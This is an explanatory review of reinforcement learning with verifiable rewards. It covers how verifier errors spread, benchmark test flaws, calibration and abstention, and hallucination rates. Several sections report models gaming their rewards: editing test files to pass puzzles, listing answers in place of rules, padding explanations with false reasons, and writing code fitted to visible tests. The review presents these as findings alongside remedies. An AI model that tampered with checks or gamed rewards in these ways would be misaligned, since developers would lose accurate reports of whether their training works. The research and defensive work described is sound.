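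The model trained without errors earned 0.890 of the possible reward on other problems. Reversing the results in up to 20% of groups reduced this by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% reduced it by two points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Errors in individual answers did more harm than errors in whole groups. When each answer had a 10% chance of having its results reversed, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though only two runs tested this.

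Other models tolerate fewer reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The Qwen result needs some caution, because Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model improved greatly even when a coin toss decided the reward.

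Plesner and colleagues point out that their experiments with random errors don't cover mistakes that a verifier makes consistently. If a test suite has no negative inputs, a program that fails only on negative numbers will pass every time, and the error won't average out.

### How a repeated error becomes a habit

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts only these two answers. In the ideal solution to the training objective, their probabilities grow by the same factor because they earn the same reward, so the right answer stays four times as common as the wrong one. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, the rejected answers nearly disappear, and the model gives the right answer about 80% of the time and the wrong one about 20%, each about four times as often as before.

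Real training approaches this solution in small steps, if at all, and the ratio can change on the way. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does. They divide answers into right ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every right answer. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

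(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of right answers fastest, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for the other two groups.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they are. The first term depends on whether the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. For example, if right answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still, training towards short answers helps the right answers but helps the accepted errors more. In other cases the first term is negative and holds the accepted errors back.

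The simplest case is a model with three possible answers, one from each group, and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of errors grows only if q is above one half. In the example above, q is 0.2, so the right answer's lead grows. If the model had started with the right answer at 5% and the accepted error at 20%, the error would have come to dominate. On a hard problem, a model may well produce an accepted error more often than the right answer.

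In a simulation with a slightly richer model, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. When the share was 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. At 50%, correctness declined from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but began wrongly. The model first learned from a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers set up both the weak check and the hint, so the experiment shows how wide the gap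 between accepted and correct answers can get, but gives little evidence of how often such a gap arises by accident.

A verifier's overall error rate matters less than whether the model finds an error often enough to learn to use it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks by deliberately adding faults to an accurate verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. With a different trigger, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

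### Errors that work on one problem or on many

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a reward on one problem affects its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. There were 64 problems, such as 3 × 4, and the model could answer with any two-digit string. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, without changing the false-positive rate.

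Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "11" as an answer to 3 × 4 but rejects it for every other problem. When the model answers another problem with "11", it gets no reward, and training makes "11" less likely there. Because the problems share parameters, this also makes "11" less likely for 3 × 4. If the verifier instead accepts "11" for all 64 problems, the model gets a reward each time it writes "11", and each reward also makes "11" more likely for the other problems.

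Before training, 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each accepted error worked on only one problem, but rose to 16.0% when one error worked on all of them. Accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own parameters.

The 16.0% is an average over ten runs, one of which ended at 56%. In the median run, the share of wrong answers fell slightly. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, that share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Sharing an error across problems therefore made it more persistent, but whether it spread depended on the size of the training steps.

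Li and colleagues derive a rough rule for whether a shared error becomes more or less common during training. It tends to become more common if it earns a reward more often than the model's answers do overall. If "11" earns a reward a quarter of the time, it tends to spread while the verifier accepts 10% of all answers, and to fade once the verifier accepts 60%. The same error can therefore spread early in training and fade later, as the acceptance rate rises. The rule leaves out other influences on the model, and the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis for why studies of larger models disagree.

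Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little harm from errors in a real test suite. Zhang trained pairs of identical models on 250 simple Python tasks, rewarding one model in each pair for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred newer ones. Zhang chose the main comparisons and set a threshold for meaningful harm before running the experiment.

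The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the newer ones. But on new problems scored with the newer tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind the model trained on the newer ones, with an upper bound of 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the rest only looked wrong because of problems with the tests. Wrong programs earned about the same share of the reward at the end of training as at the start, and that share showed no growth when training was extended to twice its length.

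Li and colleagues' hypothesis would explain this, because the errors had little in common. In the largest category Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the models had written the same kinds of wrong output before training. A mistake that happened to pass the tests for one task didn't help with the next. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

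*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that worked on all 1,000 logic puzzles in its experiments. Each puzzle describes some trains, including which of them go east, and the model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The model can instead list the eastbound trains, and a verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction will accept the list. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, since a rule still works with the new names but a list doesn't.

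GPT-5-nano gave answers that passed only the first check on 368 of the 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-mini did so on about 83 when it reasoned at length and on none when it reasoned briefly, and the full GPT-5 did so on four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. But outsiders can only guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut.

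A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, changing only which check supplied the reward. When the weak check supplied it, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak-check score kept rising while the strict-check score levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the strict check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

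### Padding an explanation with false reasons

A verifier can also reward a model for adding false claims to true ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program considers ten features of a request, with 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features had decided each case.

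Suppose the program blocks an email because the file is confidential and the recipient works elsewhere. A common way to score an explanation is to check whether the features it cites are enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites these two features passes. One that also cites the sender's job and the email software still passes, although neither affected the decision.

With this check as the reward, the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had decided the case. The trained model's explanations averaged 0.940 on the check, but their true score, which penalizes irrelevant reasons, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the true score as the reward raised that score to 0.871.

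Checking only the decision failed in a different way. The model nearly always stated correctly whether the program had allowed or blocked the request, so the answers in a group usually earned the same reward. In 137 of 150 steps the advantages were all zero, and the explanations didn't improve.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The rate was 20.8% for the verifier that allowed padding and 50.4%, about chance, for the one that checked only the decision. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. When they repeated the experiment with other models and software, the verifier that allowed padding again did harm. The harm was statistically clear in seven of ten repetitions, but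 its size varied too much to predict.

### Learning to cheat from examples

Some models can change the check itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as a programming task. For example, a model might have to make 22 using 3, 5 and 7 once each (3 × 5 + 7). The model could also edit the files that stated the puzzle and tested the solution. The reward depended on the test, including any edits the model had made, while the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

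Only two of eight models learned to tamper with the files through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then tried training models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do, but 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files. The models still almost never cheated after training on the examples, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after training on the examples.

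The habit carried over to other programming problems in a different form. Among the trained Qwen model's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, a model judge classified 38% as written to fit those tests instead of solving the problem, up from 3% before any of this training. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with people's, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

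The formula from Moya and colleagues helps explain why a few examples matter. An answer that a model never gives can't earn a reward, however weak the verifier is. Training on examples of cheating makes the model cheat often enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen the behavior. A developer who tests a verifier on a model that has never cheated may therefore wrongly conclude that the verifier is safe to use after the model has been trained on another model's solutions, which may include cheating.

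### The same errors in benchmarks

Developers use similar checks to measure finished models, so the same errors can distort published scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, with tests that check whether a model has fixed them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

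The tests also accept wrong solutions. In another 2026 audit, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a program repeatedly tried to find a faulty repair that would pass, and it succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. According to Zhang, the same audit examined 134 public submissions to the benchmark and found inflated success rates on the tasks with weak tests. The two kinds of error won't reliably cancel out, because a model that exploits weak tests gains more from them than one that doesn't.

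Cheating can make a measurement almost impossible to interpret. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating.

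### Finding weaknesses before training

Adding tests is the most obvious remedy. In Zhang's experiment, it removed the false reward but didn't make the models much better at programming. Removing the false reward is still useful, because developers judge whether training is working partly by the reward. Zhang also found a way to locate weak tests before training that takes little compute. The original model writes 16 solutions to each task, and a program counts those that pass the original tests but fail the newer ones. This count predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

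New tests also need checking, because tests added to catch wrong answers can reject correct ones. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified that found the faulty repairs, 61.9% of the extra tests written by language models were defective and rejected even the known correct solution.

Programmers use fuzzing to find faults in software by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied this method to verifiers by generating answers known to be wrong and counting how many passed. Ray started with deliberately flawed verifiers and repaired them one fault at a time.

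| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | After an intermediate repair | After the last repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 83% | 23%, when it required a marked final answer | 0%, when it compared numbers more strictly |
| Simple programs | 55% | 26%, when it checked returned values instead of printed text | 0%, when it added hidden tests |

The zeros apply only to the wrong answers that Ray generated, and nobody trained a language model with the repaired verifiers. Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared somewhere in the text but not as a properly marked final answer. A stricter program accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats, so it could reject right answers in real use.

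Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their multiplication verifier that removed the same number of false positives, or wrong answers the verifier accepted. The resulting models differed in accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. The better repair removed errors the model makes on many problems, which suggests fixing those first. Counting the remaining false positives wouldn't show the difference between the two repairs.

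### Checking how the model got there

A verifier can check steps as well as the result. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that run errands on a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or ordering a cab. An agent may read anything, but a verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of expected actions written by people. It requires an exact match for details such as which contact the agent changed and uses a language model to assess free text. It also checks that dependent actions happen in the right order and on time.

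On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. When a model judge assessed the runs without these rules, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. The comparison measured accuracy on a fixed set of runs and did not test whether the verifier would stay accurate when used as a reward. The method also requires people to write down the right actions for each errand in advance.

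Without such a list, developers can train a model to score the steps, but the scores may depend on style. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with such scores as rewards lost 43% of its gain when researchers reworded its answers. The exact score that Arunkumar and colleagues used doesn't have this weakness, but they could calculate it only because they had the program that made the decisions.

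A simple check on the files can be enough to counter tampering. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a model passed the test without solving the original puzzle. In their setup, passing this way always involved editing a file, so a program could detect it by comparing the file with the original. Cheating fell below 20% while the model kept improving at the puzzle. Removing the tampered examples before training worked even better, keeping cheating near zero. Telling the model in the prompt not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but the strictest version left the model unable to solve any puzzles.

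*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle to test an additional reward for answers that resemble human demonstrations. The model solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward and rarely cheated, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. The researchers don't claim that the method always prevents cheating, and it depends on most of the demonstrations being honest.

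### Why the training record isn't enough

Developers can't identify accepted errors from the rewards alone, because a wrong answer that passes the check receives the same reward as a right one. If they know the verifier's error rates, they can still adjust the rewards so that right and wrong answers earn the correct amounts on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that such corrections improved a small Qwen model, even when the errors depended on the format of the answer. One version became less effective when the researchers overestimated the error rates.

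Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit with an argument like the one about the poet's birthday. The verifier gives the same rewards whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so no program that uses only the training record can tell which. No adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also making right answers less common. Developers need some information about correctness from another source.

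In the digit-replacement task, the researchers audited accepted answers by comparing them with the full correct sequence. They then adjusted training to make the errors they had found less likely, while letting the overall acceptance rate rise as before. The model got 97.2% of new problems right when every accepted answer was audited, compared with 2.2% without audits. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers still gave 95.2%, because the model kept making the same mistake, copying the hint. The audits were also easy to do, because a program could work out the correct sequence.

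## Whether training on checked tasks makes other answers more truthful

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no program to check the answer, even if the chatbot learned to reason on problems that did. Suppose someone asks how long a bridge had stood when engineers demolished it in 1987. The model has to recall that the bridge opened in 1932 and subtract. If it hasn't learned the opening date, it should answer "I don't know." Training on mathematics could improve the subtraction without teaching the model anything about the bridge, and it could also make the model less likely to answer "I don't know" when it should. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for improvements in reasoning, factual accuracy and admitting ignorance.

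### Reasoning skill and judged quality

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the training questions and the reward, so comparing two finished models can't show which difference mattered. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was not given a stored answer.

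In the table, MATH-500 and HumanEval measure mathematics and programming. The last two columns show how often a model judge preferred the response over one from another model.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
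| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The scores in mathematics and code hardly depend on the training prompts or the reward. A model trained only on chat requests did about as well on MATH-500 as one trained on mathematics with a verifier. The model trained with the verifier did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%. Better formatting doesn't explain the gains, because reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6%.

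So reasoning skill transfers between checked and open-ended tasks. But Shao and colleagues found that a related Qwen model improved in mathematics even when it was rewarded at random. None of the eight main training runs here used a random reward, so some of the gain may come from habits that almost any reward would strengthen.

Training with a verifier raised the open-ended scores well above the base model's, but they stayed far below those of the model trained on chat with a reward model. More checked data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many web questions with the same verifier, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, all the scores fell but their order stayed the same.

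These scores, like those in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of rewards, measure what judges like and give no direct evidence about whether the responses are more often true.

### Factual accuracy

Practising competition mathematics gives a model no new information about bridges. It might still help the model use facts it already has, for example by training it to check whether two dates are consistent.

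The test closest to factual accuracy in Yin and colleagues' experiment is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. The base model scored 43.4%, as did the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The model trained on web questions with a verifier scored 38.9%, and the one trained on chat with a reward model scored 49.0%. Each of these last two scores differs from the base model's by about ten questions. When the chat training used two smaller reward models, trained on the same preference data, the scores were only 41.9% and 42.9%. The results show no reliable change in either direction.

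Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on subjects it hadn't practised. Training on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward raised its average accuracy on five other sets of questions from 47.8% to 52.5%. Those sets included trivia, science questions and questions with supporting passages, so better reasoning could explain the rise. Training on questions about Wikipedia passages raised accuracy on those questions from 39.7% to 63.0%, but accuracy on six other sets rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

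Newer commercial models do recall more facts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of recall without search. But a new model may differ from its predecessor in size, training text and every stage of post-training, so we can't attribute the improvement to training on checked tasks.

### Questions that have no answer

Suppose a researcher tells a model that a baker sold 12 loaves in the morning and some more in the afternoon, then asks for the day's total. The right response is that there isn't enough information. Researchers use such questions to test whether a model will decline to answer, because they know nobody could answer them.

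*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) tested four models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training, all four declined to answer unanswerable questions less often, whether the questions were about mathematics or facts. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

This may be because an admission of ignorance gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so its advantage under GRPO is never positive. If all the training problems are solvable, training also includes no cases where the model should decline to answer.

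Models trained to reason at length show the same weakness. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The additional training made them more accurate but worse at recognising when to abstain. Giving one of them, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget had the same two effects. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

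Reasoning models often fail to abstain from unsolvable problems, even though they carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, according to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025). *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning made models abstain more reliably, but the models trained this way had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

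### Hallucination rates of reasoning models

In April 2025, OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. These models are now old, but their results show why a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy rate.

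AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports both. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. Models work without search and receive an instruction to answer only if they are confident. Another model then sorts each response into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The main measures are

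accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of its answers are false. Suppose one model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. Another model gets 65 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 5. Its rate is 30/35, or 86%, although it gave the same number of wrong answers.

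The next table shows what share of all questions each model got right and wrong. Some entries were calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, then rounded. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, so they aren't comparable with the rows above.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
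|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of only 36%. In the v1.1 results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score because it gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1.

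Knowledge and abstention can change separately, most clearly in Google's models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google DeepMind had measured a large improvement in recall between them. The rate then fell to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%. OpenAI's rate also fell in 2026, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

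A model can therefore get better at reasoning without having a high hallucination rate. But outsiders don't know what Google and OpenAI changed, so they can't tell from the falling rates whether training on checked tasks helped, did nothing, or did damage that another stage of training repaired. The instruction to abstain when unsure also matters, because few users include one in their questions.

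The net score has a weakness too, because a model that never answers gets 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. Like any test with stored answers, AA-Omniscience also can't detect errors in its sources.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also reports on errors in ordinary use, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but the number of factual errors in responses fell by only 3%. Longer responses could explain the difference, because they contain more claims that might be wrong. OpenAI cautions that these conversations don't represent its overall traffic.

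### What search changes

A model with a search tool can look up when the bridge opened. Its answer then depends more on whether it finds a good source and reports it accurately than on what it learned in training.

HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. HalluHard and AA-Omniscience calculate their rates differently, so their figures aren't comparable.

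Search helped most with invented references. On the research questions, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed the check fell from 38.6% to 7% with search, and the share of its claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checks that a cited article exists will miss the unsupported claims.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Models that reasoned more gave longer answers with more claims, which created more room for error.

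### Scoring the stated confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on how confident the model sounds. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.30 whether it states 30% or 100% confidence, so training does nothing to keep the stated confidence accurate.

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. If q is the stated confidence, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

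reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If its stated confidence is 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40. If its stated confidence is 30%, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09.

| Stated confidence | Average reward, right or wrong only | Average reward with the penalty |
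|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

In general, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence q earns 2pq − q² on average. This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns the most by stating 30% confidence, and it would earn more with an answer that is more likely to be right, if its stated confidence matched that higher chance.

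With the squared error alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it wouldn't be enough with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit. A model that gave its best answer, with a 30% chance of being right, and stated 30% confidence would then average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

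Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They also ran a version with 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A score of 0 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy, practised task | Calibration error, practised task | Calibration error, other tasks |
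|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Passages, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Passages, reward with penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, reward with penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The right-or-wrong reward worsened calibration only on other tasks. On the practised task, calibration error fell, probably because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed constantly high, rather than because it had learned to judge its own answers. After training on passages, it was wrong on 37% of questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

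The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the model reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped, but the reward mattered more. When the researchers asked the model trained with the plain reward to reason this way, its calibration error on the practised task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty reached 0.09 without such reasoning.

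The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the model trained with the plain reward wasn't trained to state its confidence. The improvement is also smaller on tasks other than the training task. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

The method also doesn't teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, the model always does at least as well by guessing and stating a low confidence as by abstaining. The stated confidence only helps users who see it and take it into account. Because answers are checked against a stored key, the model learns to predict whether its answer will match the key, including where the key is wrong.

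### Rewarding "I don't know"

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added partial credit for abstaining to the reward in RLVR. Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included a standard set of competition mathematics problems, so they don't establish that a model would become equally careful about history or medicine.

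Choosing the size of the reward for "I don't know" is harder than the exam arithmetic suggests, because GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, and a group contains seven attempts and one "I don't know". There is about a 70% chance that all seven attempts fail, leaving "I don't know" as the only response with a reward. Its advantage is then +2.65 whether that reward is 0.5 or 0.05, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training would push the model towards answering "I don't know" to a problem it could have learned to solve.

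*KARL* (2026) tries to avoid this kind of trade-off by tying the reward to the boundary of what the model knows. Developers who take this approach have to keep re-estimating that boundary during training, because the model may learn to solve problems it should have declined earlier. The paper's review of earlier work also describes ordinary RLVR as tending to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

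## Open-ended claims and the checks available for them

A reward for "I don't know" only makes sense if the developer can also tell right answers from wrong ones, and many questions have no answer key. Suppose a government put €40 billion into a failing bank one October. The country went through a recession but not a depression, and somebody asks a chatbot whether the rescue prevented a depression. A full answer will contain several claims, some much easier to check than others.

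### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is easy to check if people agree on what it means, can observe whether it came true, don't have to wait long, and can afford the test.

| Claim | Agreed meaning | Observable outcome | Delay | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government put in €40 billion on 13 October | Yes | Yes, in the public accounts | None | A few minutes' work |
| Output will fall by less than 10% in the next two years (a forecast made that October) | Yes | Yes, in the official statistics | Two years | Small |
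| The rescue prevented a depression | Only after somebody defines "depression" | No, because nobody can see the same country without the rescue | Waiting doesn't help | No test exists |

Economists have no official definition of a depression. One rule of thumb is a fall in output of more than 10%, but someone who cares more about prolonged unemployment could accept every statistic and still disagree about whether a downturn was a depression.

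A claim can also be clear but uncheckable because nobody measures the outcome. In a test described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecasting system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One of its reasons was that such a fall might be impossible to demonstrate, since the country doesn't routinely count colds.

Recent news yields relatively few checkable questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Each question came with a source that would settle it, a date and an answer format. For the question of who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, for example, the source was the parliament's official announcement. A second model rejected 60% of the 745,000 candidates, most often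 because the article didn't settle the answer unambiguously. Further filters, including one that removed questions with numerical answers, left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the candidates.

### Training on forecasts

In that October, an economist could have put the chance of a depression at 30%, and two years later the output figures would have shown whether one had come. Developers can train models on such forecasts. The model states a probability p, and its penalty is the Brier score:

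penalty = (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the depression comes and 0.09 if it doesn't. Like the confidence penalty that Damani and colleagues used, this penalty is lowest on average when the stated probability is accurate. It is also a truth signal about the event, because the forecast is scored against what happened rather than what anyone expected.

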